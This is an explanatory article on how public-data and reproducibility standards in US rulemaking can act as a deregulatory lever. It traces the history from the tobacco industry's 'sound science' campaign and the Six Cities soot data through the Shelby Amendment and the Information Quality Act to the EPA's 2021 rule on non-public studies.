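# Public-data and reproducibility standards as a way to deregulate, and what they would mean for evidence of AI risk

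## What is an evidence standard, and when does it work as a deregulatory lever?

An evidence standard is a rule or principle that governs which evidence a regulator may use, how much weight to give it, or how much the regulator needs before acting. Legislatures, courts and agencies all set such standards. Most attract little notice, but public-data and reproducibility standards are contested. A public-data standard requires an agency to rely only, or mainly, on studies whose underlying data anyone can obtain. A reproducibility standard restricts it to results that outsiders can obtain again.

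Supporters present public-data and reproducibility standards as transparency measures. Critics answer that much research on health and the environment uses records that nobody may lawfully publish, so requiring public data can remove the grounds for regulating. When that happens, the standard works as a deregulatory lever, meaning that its effect, intended or not, is to prevent, weaken or repeal regulation. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because companies and governments hold much of the evidence about its risks.

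### From statute to court review

The US Congress passes a statute giving an agency power over some problem, and the regulations the agency then writes can have the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. It may change the proposal in response. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and answers to the comments, and the rule normally takes effect 30 days later. For significant rules, a White House office reviews both the proposal and the final text before each is published.

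People harmed by the rule can sue. A court may vacate (cancel) the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority under the statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. The judges examine the rulemaking record, the documents the agency relied on.

Window blinds make a good example. Young children can strangle themselves in the cords. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted at least 209 fatal and near-miss strangulations among children aged eight and under between January 2009 and December 2021. In January 2022 it proposed to eliminate hazardous cords from custom-made blinds, as the industry's voluntary standard already did for stock products. It received 2,060 written comments, held a hearing, and in November 2022 voted unanimously for a final rule covering all custom products made after 30 May 2023.

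The manufacturers' trade association sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which suspended the rule before it could take effect. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), three judges then vacated the rule because the Commission had kept its incident reports from the public during the rulemaking, had estimated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock ones, and had no good reason for giving the industry only 180 days to comply.

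### Admissibility, weight, sufficiency and burden of proof

Evidence is admissible if a regulator may use it at all. The Commission built its database from newspaper clippings, consumer complaints, death certificates, hospital and medical examiners' reports, and its own investigations. A scientific journal might have rejected much of that material, but the judges did not object to the Commission's using it. US administrative law is permissive about admissibility. Even for formal, trial-like hearings, the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* text allows "any oral or documentary evidence" and has agencies exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. If the law had limited the Commission to publicly available records, it would have had to discard the hospital reports regardless of their accuracy.

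The Commission's rule covered only custom blinds, but in 123 of the 209 reported incidents it could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom. The trade association added that the data were anecdotal and did not give the age of the products, and that a spike in 2009 and 2010 may have come from Roman shades, a hazard it had since addressed in its voluntary standard. These are reasons to give the reports less weight for some purposes, but not to throw them out. The Commission did weigh evidence badly when it set its deadline, because it relied on the word of one manufacturer against that of 401 other commenters, the Small Business Administration and its own staff. An agency can also decide in advance how much weight to give different kinds of evidence, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in a 2021 rule that favoured studies with publicly available data.

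Sufficiency is about whether the evidence as a whole is enough to support a finding. The court required "substantial evidence", meaning as much as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, and called this "not a high bar". The Commission easily met that standard on the danger itself, since a blind with no cord cannot strangle a child, and the judges did not require an experiment to prove it. But the same record could not support the Commission's finding that the rule's benefits, which it put at roughly $23 million, bore a reasonable relationship to the costs, because the price data came almost entirely from stock products.

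The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. Congress put it on the Commission, which had to find, among other things, that the rule was reasonably necessary, that the industry's voluntary standard would be inadequate, and that no less burdensome requirement would be adequate. The manufacturers did not have to show that cords were safe. In court, the trade association had the smaller burden of showing that the missing reports had prejudiced it, which it met by showing that it had "something useful to say" about them.

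When the evidence is evenly balanced, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The U.S. Labor Department used to let people claiming benefits, including for black lung disease, win in such cases. The Supreme Court struck down that practice in 1994 in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*. As USLegal's *Burdens of Proof in Adjudicative Hearings* summarises the holding, "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act means the burden of persuasion, so the party asking for an order loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The provision governs formal hearings, not ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, but a regulator that must justify its rule is in much the same position.

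An admissibility rule has force because the four interact. If an agency carries the burden of proof and the rule excludes a third of its studies, the agency may fail the sufficiency test even though that test hasn't changed.

### What counts as checking a study

Researchers use "reproducible" loosely, which makes regulations that use the word ambiguous. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes three checks. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. Reanalysis, which the Center calls a robustness check, means trying other defensible methods on the same data. Replication means asking the same question with new data.

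The three produce different results. SCORE, a US-funded programme involving 865 researchers, applied all of them to social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports the results.

| Check | Data | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | 54% of 143 papers matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
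| Reanalysis | Original | Reasonable alternatives | 74% of analyses, across 100 papers, reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | New | Same question | 49% of 164 papers succeeded |

Performance on one check was only weakly related to performance on another. This can happen because a researcher who reruns faulty code on the same data will get the same wrong answer. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) also points out that a sound and fully documented study may still fail to replicate.

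Publishing only the raw data is often a poor way to make a study checkable. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final, cleaned dataset, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Most of the difficulty was in working out how the authors had processed the raw data, including which cases they dropped and how they built their variables.

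Results can sometimes be checked without publishing the data. Replication requires a good description of the method but not the original data, while reproduction requires that some people, though not everyone, have access to the data. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, works under a government-wide standard that influential results should be "capable of being substantially reproduced" by "qualified third parties", which could include an auditor bound to secrecy.

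### Why some evidence stays non-public

Privacy is the most common reason health research data aren't public. Hospitals cannot post patient records, and the reports behind the window-cord rule described the deaths of identifiable children.

Some laboratory instruments process their readings with algorithms that the manufacturer keeps secret, and the National Academies list such proprietary restrictions among the obstacles to rerunning a study. When a company gives a regulator a trade secret, US law often protects it as confidential business information. That protection has limits. US pesticide law, for example, protects manufacturing processes but lets the public obtain most safety test data on registered products.

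Sometimes the content itself is dangerous to publish. In 2011 two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full.

The last reason is classification, the only one that rests on a government's claim of national security. The standard example is the design of nuclear weapons. Congress has also exempted rules about military and foreign affairs functions from the notice-and-comment process, so the public may have no chance to ask what those rules are based on.

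Any of these reasons can be used to withhold more than it justifies. The Commission told the court it had withheld its incident reports to protect personal, medical and manufacturers' information. The judges replied that it could have blacked out the sensitive parts and released the rest.

### The case for openness

People who want regulators to use open evidence have a strong case, partly because outsiders can check open data for fraud and error. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records, supplied by the company Surgisphere, which suggested that hydroxychloroquine might harm Covid-19 patients. The World Health Organization put clinical trials of the drug on hold, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*. Outsiders doubted the data, and three of the study's four authors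 commissioned an independent review. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. Two weeks after publication, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could no longer vouch for their sources. Decisions about patients had relied on data that three of the study's authors could not verify. But the reviewers had asked only for private access, so settling the matter did not require publishing any patient's records.

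Secrecy can also protect a product. A review article in 2000 concluded that the weed killer Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Lawsuit documents released in 2017 included an email in which a Monsanto employee recalled that the company had done the writing and the named scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The journal retracted the article only in 2025, after other papers had cited it 614 times (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). According to the retraction notice, excerpted by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2025), the article based its conclusions on cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies. Readers could not look those studies up in any journal, and for 17 years they did not know who had written the article. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgments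 disclosed the company's part, and Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues want the retraction reversed (*Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). The retraction does not establish that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes cancer, or that Monsanto's studies were wrong.

Most mistakes are more ordinary than this. Researchers in SCORE precisely reproduced 77% of papers when the authors had shared data and code, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing lets others find mistakes, though the comparison does not prove that it makes papers more accurate, since careful authors may share more. The judges in the window-cord case found several mistakes in the Commission's tables, including a line that gave 54.4% of 134,867 shipments as zero.

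The remaining argument is that an agency with the power to make binding rules should have to show people its reasons and let them respond. The D.C. Circuit has described this as a legal duty to make the most critical facts behind a rule public and leave them "exposed to refutation". The same court has held that making agencies obtain and publish the data behind every study they use would be "impractical and unnecessary". The Commission lost because it already had the reports and withheld them.

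### Telling a lever from a quality check

A standard can serve every aim in that case for openness and still exclude sound evidence. Four features, all visible in the standard's text and use, help readers judge whether it does.

1. Whether it binds both sides' evidence. Suppose an agency must ignore a hospital study because the patient records are closed, yet may approve a pesticide on the maker's unpublished tests. Restricting products has become harder and permitting them has not. Even-handed wording can tilt the same way if one side's case depends more on confidential records, so the thing to look at is which studies actually drop out.

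2. Whether it reaches back to old studies. Scientists who promised their subjects confidentiality decades ago cannot easily renegotiate, and some are dead. Norms have moved as well: among the journals SCORE sampled, the share requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, according to Western University of Health Sciences' *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 older papers that the researchers assessed. A strict public-data rule would strike out about three in four of them, right or wrong.

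3. Who may grant exemptions, and on what grounds. A scientific panel applying published criteria is one thing, and a political appointee deciding study by study is another. Under the standard that NIST follows, each agency may define which information counts as "influential" and so has to meet the stricter transparency requirements. That is a good deal of discretion, though NIST, which does not regulate, expects to issue no such information.

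4. Whether it offers any way to check non-public data. Redaction, a secure reading room or an outside auditor would each let a confidential study pass on its merits. With none of them, confidentiality alone sinks the study.

A standard that does badly on all four is hard to distinguish from a ban on certain kinds of research.

An evidence standard can work as a deregulatory lever whatever the motives of the people applying it. The window-cord judges applied a general duty of disclosure and accepted that the cords were dangerous, but they still struck down the safety rule. The Consumer Federation of America, which had supported the rule as lifesaving, pointed to a two-year-old killed by a window covering in July 2023, though the rule probably would not have prevented that death because it covered only products made after that May. The Commission had also made mistakes with its costs and its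 deadline, so the outcome cannot be attributed to the withheld reports alone. To show that an evidence standard worked as a lever, a critic has to name the studies it removed or discounted and show that the regulator would have acted differently if it had been able to use them.

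## Where did the demand for public data in regulation come from?

In the early 1990s, American tobacco companies fought a government finding that second-hand smoke causes cancer. A few years later, car makers, oil companies and other manufacturers fought new limits on soot. Both groups asked for the data behind the studies that threatened them and wanted laws requiring researchers to hand it over. Congress passed two relevant laws, in 1998 and 2000. Between 2014 and 2017, the House of Representatives passed bills that would have gone much further.

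The tobacco part of this history is unusually well documented because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, many of them under a 1998 settlement with 46 states. Researchers seldom have comparable access to other industries' internal documents.

### The tobacco industry and "sound science"

In a 1992 risk assessment, the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen and attributed 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers to it. The tobacco industry had tried to stop the report's release. According to HealthDay's *Study: Tobacco Industry Tried to Stall Secondhand Smoke Report*, Philip Morris's board heard a presentation in June 1992 that used the phrase "Sand in the Gears" for the effort to delay the report. That same year, the industry asked the White House for an executive order imposing new standards on risk assessments, to keep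 the EPA from releasing the report as it stood.

That failed, and in June 1993 the companies sued the EPA. An R.J. Reynolds lawyer said the agency had "put politics over science", according to *Tobacco Firms Sue EPA Over Secondhand Smoke Finding* (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the EPA improved its report in response to the industry's valid criticisms. She considers the science sound and notes that the industry later won in court on procedural grounds.

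Meanwhile, the tobacco industry ran a public relations campaign for "sound science". A draft resource book in the tobacco archive, *Bad Science* (1993), offers messages about government scientists bending research to political ends. It lists tobacco smoke alongside asbestos, pesticides, dioxin and radon, so a reader could support the campaign without defending cigarettes. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises a study of the archive by the university's researchers. They concluded that Philip Morris had secretly tried to change the standards of scientific proof, and that the standards it promoted would have made it virtually impossible to prove the hazards of second-hand smoke.

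One of those standards was a numerical threshold. Philip Morris wanted European officials to disregard any relative risk below 2.0, where exposure less than doubles the rate of disease. A large European study published in 1998 found that nonsmokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, a relative risk of 1.16. The threshold would have required officials to ignore that result, however well the study was done. Small relative risks deserve extra scrutiny because a modest bias can produce them, but a small increase in risk can also mean many deaths when millions of people are exposed.

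Philip Morris also wanted the data from particular studies, including one by Elizabeth Fontham on second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Bero describes a strategy of first asking researchers for their data, then suing for it, then pressing for laws that would release it. Borkowski (2007) reproduces an industry document that lists "best case" results of the legislative step. In one, Congress requires data sharing, and "we get the Fontham study and prove it does not show any association" between smoke and disease, a result the writer had settled on before the industry had the data. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, then cannot act, and smoking bans stop or disappear.

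### The 1996 memo to R.J. Reynolds

The lawyer Christopher Horner set out the procedural approach most fully in the *Horner Memo to R.J. Reynolds*, which he sent to two men at the company on 23 December 1996 and which appeared online in 2017. He told them that the EPA would probably soon have to re-examine second-hand smoke. The only way to get a level playing field, he wrote, was to build "explicit procedural hurdles" that the agency would have to clear before issuing scientific reports. He saw "virtually no chance" of success if the campaign was openly about tobacco smoke, so he advised R.J. Reynolds to work behind the scenes, argue about process instead of scientific substance, and let the National Association of Manufacturers take the lead because it wasn't identified with a single industry.

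Horner proposed four criteria for government science. Outsiders should have a fair chance to review and influence it, and the public should be able to follow how an agency reached its conclusions. Someone working from the record should be able to reproduce the answer. Independent groups, given all the available knowledge, should arrive at the same one. Few scientists would object to these aims, but Horner's plan for using them makes them look like a way to deregulate. The government's work on second-hand smoke and on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, would be among the first test cases, and the agency would have to suspend the disputed findings in the meantime.

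Others shared Horner's complaint that an agency could publish a scientific assessment, and states or the press could act on it, years before the agency issued a regulation that a company could challenge in court. Horner thought his scheme "merely ensures a fair hearing". His memo was a proposal from a lawyer looking for work, and it offered reproducibility to a tobacco company, R.J. Reynolds, as a way to obstruct a finding. He suggested starting with the EPA's new proposal on fine particles, because it affected nearly every industry. The memo does not prove that R.J. Reynolds adopted the plan.

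### Two studies of soot

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Much of the case for regulating them came from two cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group of people to see who falls ill or dies.

Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study as *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993). For the other study, *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study* (1995), Arden Pope and colleagues matched air pollution records to volunteers whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1982.

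| | Six Cities | Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Places | 6 cities | 151 metropolitan areas |
| Follow-up | 14 to 16 years | 1982 to 1989 |
| Death rate in the most polluted places, relative to the least polluted | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.08 to 1.47 | 1.09 to 1.26 |

A ratio of 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and neither study's interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Both teams adjusted for smoking and other personal risks. Both found that pollution was associated with deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not with deaths from other causes, which is roughly what one would expect if pollution caused the deaths. Both teams warned that they could not rule out the influence of some other, unmeasured difference between polluted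 and clean places. Both ratios are well below the threshold of 2.0 that Philip Morris had wanted in Europe.

In July 1997 the EPA set its first standards for fine particles, an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air and a daily limit of 65. It expected the new rules on soot and smog to save 15,000 lives a year, according to DieselNet's *Final US standards for particulate matter and ozone* (1997). The EPA based the particle standard on the Six Cities study and many others. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) gives the EPA's estimate of the cost as $6 to $8 billion, while industry spokesmen talked of hundreds of billions.

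### "Harvard, release the data!"

The demand for the data began as a scientific request. In May 1994 George Wolff, a General Motors scientist who chaired the EPA's outside committee on clean air science, and Roger McClellan, who ran a research institute with chemical industry funding, wrote to the head of the EPA. They argued that at least two groups should analyse the same data, because separating the effect of particles from those of weather, smoking and other pollutants was very complex. They did not accuse anyone of misconduct. Their request was reasonable regardless of their industry ties, because the studies would support an expensive regulation.

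By 1997 companies were using the request for raw data to argue for delay. *Mandating the Release of Health Research Data* (Thurston, 1998) traces how this happened. Thurston, an air pollution scientist, opposed forced release but quotes the other side's letters at length. A coalition of more than 500 companies, associations and interest groups cited Wolff and McClellan, asked for the Six Cities data to go into the public file, and urged the EPA to keep its old standards until others had assessed the studies. One commenter argued that without the raw data the EPA had "no legal alternative" but to conclude that no new standard was appropriate. Mobil took out newspaper advertisements about the unreleased data. When Dockery went to Congress to testify, he met protesters in white lab coats from Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group, who demanded on their signs that Harvard release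 the data.

The Harvard team refused to publish its data, partly because it had promised participants confidentiality. The Harvard Crimson's *Researchers Refuse to Release Data* quotes Dockery as saying that anybody who wanted to come and analyse the data could do so, but that the team would not "just throw it out there and put it on the Web". James Ware, then the school's acting dean, later recalled that nobody relished having "a hostile group combing through your data".

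They had some grounds for that fear. Paul Fischer, a medical researcher in Georgia, had found that 51% of a sample of three- to six-year-olds could match Joe Camel, the cartoon character in R.J. Reynolds's advertising, with a cigarette. The company subpoenaed his records and reportedly asked for the names and telephone numbers of all the children. His college handed over documents, and he resigned. The company did not need the names to test his finding. It later funded a study of 790 other children, which found a recognition rate of 52%.

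The EPA wanted the data released but would not make release a condition of using the studies. Its head, Carol Browner, told the *Boston Globe* that she would "always err on the side of public disclosure", and a senior official asked the researchers to make their data available as quickly as possible. But the agency told commenters that it had relied on the published papers, not the raw data, and that it would need to review raw data only in extreme cases, such as credible allegations of fraud. It called reviewing the data behind every study "impractical and unnecessary", words that the D.C. Circuit later adopted. The EPA added that if agencies could use only studies whose raw data they had independently analysed, they would lose much plainly relevant science.

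Harvard eventually gave its data to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry funded jointly. The institute reanalyzed both cohort studies and confirmed their main findings in 2000, after Congress had acted.

### The Shelby Amendment

Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, made the first attempt to require public data. His 1997 amendment would have required researchers with federal grants to publish their raw data within 90 days of first reporting a result, except in defence research and in cases where publication would harm commercial interests. He told colleagues that "sunshine is the best antiseptic," but a House committee voted the amendment down by 34 to 19.

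In October 1998 Senator Richard Shelby, also a Republican from Alabama, added two sentences to a huge spending bill, and they became law without a hearing. They required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and rules, to make all data from federally funded research at universities, hospitals and other non-profit institutions available through the Freedom of Information Act. That act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it had not previously covered data that a grantee held and the agency had never obtained.

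OMB had to turn the two sentences into a workable rule. Its first attempt drew over 9,000 comments, about 55% supportive and 37% opposed, according to AIP's *New Revision to OMB Data Availability Regulation* (1999). The final version, in *OMB Circular A-110* (1999), was much narrower than Shelby's wording. A person may request data only if they relate to published findings that an agency has cited in support of an action with the force of law. The agency must then ask the researcher for the data, who must provide them within a reasonable time. OMB excluded trade secrets, commercial information, and medical or similar information that could identify a participant. The exclusion for identifying information would protect much of what Harvard had refused to publish.

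The Shelby Amendment also dealt only with access to data. An agency could still use a study even if the exclusions kept all of the study's data private. And because the amendment covered research under federal grants, a company could still keep its own studies private.

Supporters said that taxpayers had paid for the research and that regulations could be very costly, so the public should be able to check the data and not have to rely on peer reviewers. Opponents expected that volunteers would stop trusting promises of confidentiality and that researchers would lose time and money preparing files for critics. The Harvard team was also divided. Dockery called the law "a direct assault on research conducted by universities", while Ware thought it was right in principle because government-funded research should be open to scrutiny and debate.

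The Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* (2013) found that people had rarely invoked the provision, and that neither the promised benefits nor the feared harms had occurred to any significant degree.

### The Information Quality Act

In 2000, Congress passed the Information Quality Act, also known as the Data Quality Act, in the same way, without a hearing and as a short provision in a spending law. Representative Jo Ann Emerson of Missouri sponsored it. The law professor Sidney Shapiro, whom Borkowski quotes, says the idea came from Jim Tozzi, a former senior OMB official who had become a consultant to regulated industries.

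The act required OMB to write guidelines for the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information that agencies publish, and each agency to write its own. Anyone affected by the information can ask the agency to correct it, and the agency must report regularly to OMB on the complaints it receives. A request can target a scientific assessment, a website or dietary advice, years before any regulation exists. Horner had wanted industry to be able to challenge government science at that stage. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act creates no legal right to correct information, so it gives petitioners little help in court.

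In the first 20 months of the new procedure, regulated businesses, trade groups and their lobbyists filed 32 of the 39 requests with potentially broad economic impact, according to a *Washington Post* count cited by Borkowski. Salt producers challenged advice to eat less salt, and appliance makers challenged data on fires in clothes dryers.

The most disputed case was over atrazine, a weed killer that American corn growers use heavily. In 2002 the biologist Tyrone Hayes reported that male frogs exposed to very low concentrations of atrazine developed abnormal sex organs, a sign that it disrupts hormones. The EPA was then deciding whether to keep atrazine on the market. Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness and growers' groups petitioned the agency to correct its statement that atrazine had hormonal effects. They argued that no validated test for hormone disruption existed, so the findings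 did not meet the standard of reliable and reproducible science. Tozzi also pointed out that scientists funded by Syngenta, atrazine's manufacturer, had failed to get the same results. Syngenta had also paid Tozzi's consultancy. In 2003 the EPA let atrazine stay on sale and declined to regulate it as a hormone disruptor until the agency had an accepted test.

That argument stretched the meaning of "reproducible". As NIST describes them, the OMB guidelines require only reproduction, which means repeating the same analysis on the same data. This would take Hayes's data but not a new experiment. If a second laboratory fails to replicate the effect, that is a reason to investigate and to give the original finding less weight, but it does not mean the finding breaches the guidelines. The petition's influence is also hard to assess, because a panel of outside scientists advising the EPA judged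 the frog evidence inconclusive in the same year.

### How much did industry write?

Tobacco companies' involvement in both laws is well documented. In *Legislating "sound science"*, Baba, Cook and colleagues (2005) found in the industry's documents that Philip Morris had worked with other companies to build coalitions, sponsor symposia on "research integrity" and draft language for the two laws. Washington Monthly reports that Tozzi circulated proposals for both laws while working for Philip Morris.

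It is less clear how much of the final text came from the industry. Bero writes that industry sponsors created the quality standards that agencies had to adopt, but OMB wrote the guidelines, after taking public comments. Baba and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the industry "played a role". Shelby's amendment also had an obvious source in the public dispute over the Six Cities data, which the Congressional Research Service treats as a key part of the amendment's origin, so he could have wanted the data released without any prompting from the industry.

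In *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, Wagner argues that neither law would exist if reformers had been required to show that the problem they wanted to solve was real. The laws' supporters wanted agencies to prove their case with better evidence, but Congress had held no hearings to find out how often agencies relied on bad science.

### The Secret Science and HONEST bills

The Six Cities and Cancer Society data came up again in 2013. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said the EPA had promised the data two years earlier and was moving ahead with new ozone limits without providing them. His committee subpoenaed the agency for the data on 1 August. According to AAPG's *Is There Something in the Air*, the EPA replied that the data included health information about people who had enrolled on a promise of confidentiality.

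Smith and his allies then tried to change which studies the EPA could use. The House passed the Secret Science Reform Act in 2014 and again in 2015, and a revised version, the Honest and Open New EPA Science Treatment (HONEST) Act, in 2017. These bills would have barred the EPA from issuing a regulation, a risk assessment or major guidance unless all the science behind it was publicly available online, in enough detail for outsiders to independently analyse it and substantially reproduce the results. The Shelby Amendment had let people request data, but these bills could have prevented the EPA from using even a good study if its records were confidential.

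The sponsors said that Americans who bear the cost of a rule should be able to see the science behind it, and that researchers could remove names and other identifying details before publishing. Opponents replied that removing names often fails to hide a person's identity when the file includes their age, town, illnesses and date of death, and that the bills would exclude some of the best long-term research on pollution. The 2017 bill partly addressed these objections. The EPA would black out personal information and trade secrets, and people who signed a confidentiality agreement could see the full version. Critics saw a new danger in this because company consultants could sign the agreement as easily as university scientists.

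These bills have no equivalent of the tobacco archive, so any claim that industry wrote them is an inference. Their reproducibility test resembles Horner's, and they targeted the same two studies that manufacturers had attacked in 1997. But by 2014 the argument had been public for almost two decades, and a congressional aide could have drafted the text from press coverage.

In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reported that the EPA relied on about 50,000 studies a year and that making a study's data public would cost between $10,000 and $30,000. It expected that under the bill the EPA would use about half as many studies and at first spend about $250 million a year making their data public. The bill allowed the agency $1 million a year for this work, enough for 100 studies at $10,000 each.

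The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2017 bill would cost at least $100 million a year if the EPA kept using as many studies as before, or about $1 million a year if it relied on far fewer. Based on what EPA officials had told it, the office expected the agency to use fewer studies. The Senate passed none of the bills.

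## How did the EPA's 2021 rule on non-public studies work, and why did it fall?

The EPA could write rules about its own use of science without Congress. In April 2018 its Administrator, Scott Pruitt, signed a proposal that would have done much of what the House's bills had tried to do. The agency revised it in 2020 and issued a final rule on 6 January 2021, under Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler. The original proposal would have excluded non-public studies, but the final rule gave them less weight instead. A federal judge cancelled the rule 26 days after it was issued, for a reason that had little to do with science.

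### From exclusion to lesser weight

The first version, the EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science* (2018), covered dose-response data, which show how the size or likelihood of harm changes with the amount of exposure to a substance. Regulators use these data to decide how strict a limit should be. For each significant regulation, the EPA would have had to ensure that the dose-response data and models behind the most important studies were public, in enough detail for outsiders to check. A footnote acknowledged that courts had sometimes let the agency use non-public data, but said the new policy "would preclude it from using such data in future regulatory actions".

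Other parts of the proposal were vaguer. One clause suggested that data could count as public even if access and use were restricted. The EPA had not decided whether to apply the rule to existing data, and asked for comments. The Administrator could grant exemptions where publishing the data was not feasible, but the proposal set no further criteria.

The proposal would also have required the EPA to reconsider, case by case, its default assumption that harm rises in a straight line from a dose of zero. If the agency assumed a safe threshold instead, it would treat exposures below that threshold as harmless. This provision could have weakened limits even where all the data were public.

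The drafters also confused replication, which takes new data, with reproduction, which reuses the original data. Their draft required enough information for the public to "replicate" a study's findings. After commenters pointed out the mistake, the EPA changed the word to "reanalyze", although its final definition mostly described reproduction.

The March 2020 supplement (Federal Register, 2020) made the rule much broader, extending it to all data and models, including tests of how a chemical dissolves in water and estimates of people's exposure. It also covered "influential scientific information", meaning assessments that are not regulations but are likely to affect important policies or business decisions. The EPA wanted the rule to cover trade secrets and identifiable medical records, so it deleted a definition that excluded them. That definition resembled the exclusions OMB had written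 for the Shelby Amendment.

In the same document, the EPA offered two ways to treat studies with closed data. Suppose there are many high-quality studies of a chemical, but outsiders can check the data from only two. Under the first option, only those two could drive the regulation, though the EPA would now accept data available only to qualified experts as well as data published in full. Under the second, the EPA would use all the high-quality studies but give greater consideration to those two.

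EPA's final rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), adopted the second option and again covered only dose-response data. It applied to "pivotal science", meaning the dose-response studies that drive the requirements or the quantitative analysis of a significant regulation or an influential assessment.

| | 2018 proposal | 2020 supplement | 2021 final rule |
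|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Dose-response data and models behind significant regulations | All data and models behind significant regulations and influential assessments | Dose-response data behind significant regulations and influential assessments |
| Studies with non-public data | Excluded, unless exempt | Either excluded or given less weight, unless experts had restricted access | Given less weight, unless experts had restricted access or the study was exempt |
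| Older studies | Undecided | Covered, but eligible for exemption | Covered, but eligible for exemption |
| Grounds for exemption | Publishing the data, or peer review, was not feasible | Technical barriers, age of the data, or conflict with confidentiality or security laws | The 2020 grounds, plus a third party's reanalysis or a favourable result on the rule's weighing factors |

The EPA said the final rule had no retrospective effect because it left existing regulations alone. But the agency regularly reviews many of its limits, and at each limit's next review it would have had to apply the rule to the old studies behind that limit.

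### One study, step by step

Suppose researchers followed 50,000 adults in 40 towns for fifteen years and compared their medical records with measurements of fine particles in the air. Deaths from heart disease were more common where the air was dirtier. The researchers had promised to keep the records confidential. In 2022 the EPA proposes a tighter limit on particles and wants to use the study. Under the rule's final text, the agency would proceed roughly as follows.

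1. It checks whether the rule applies. It does, because this is a significant regulation proposed after 6 January 2021. The study's age and funding make no difference. If the rule conflicts with the Clean Air Act, the Act prevails.

2. It assesses the study's quality. It considers whether the methods were sound, whether the results suit its purpose, how fully the researchers documented their work and handled uncertainty, and how much independent review there has been. It then uses the best and most relevant studies to decide whether particles cause heart deaths at all. Here the confidential study has not yet lost any weight.

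3. It decides whether the study is pivotal. If the EPA uses the study's results to choose the new limit or to calculate how many deaths the limit would prevent, then it is. If the study only adds background support, the restriction on non-public data does not apply.

4. It looks for access to the data. The public cannot see the records. But if qualified experts can reanalyse them in a secure facility, or under an agreement with the university, the study gets the same "greater consideration" as one with public data. If they can't, it gets "lesser consideration".

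5. It decides how much less. The EPA must consider nine factors, among them how good the study is compared with those whose data are accessible, how many accessible studies there are, how far the conclusions depend on this one, and whether other evidence supports it. It may add any other relevant factor.

6. The Administrator may exempt the study and restore its full weight. This one would qualify on at least two grounds if its data were complete before 6 January 2021, since publishing them would also conflict with privacy law. The Administrator could still refuse.

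7. The EPA names the study and explains briefly why it gave it lesser consideration, or records the reasons for an exemption.

If the experts have no access and the Administrator grants no exemption, the study counts fully towards the finding that particles kill people, but less towards the finding of how many they kill at a given concentration. The second finding determines the limit. The rule contained no formula for the discount, so officials could have reduced the study's influence slightly or almost to nothing. The EPA added to the uncertainty by explaining that a better study with closed data might deserve greater consideration than a mediocre one with open data, although under the regulation itself closed studies "will" get less unless the Administrator exempts them.

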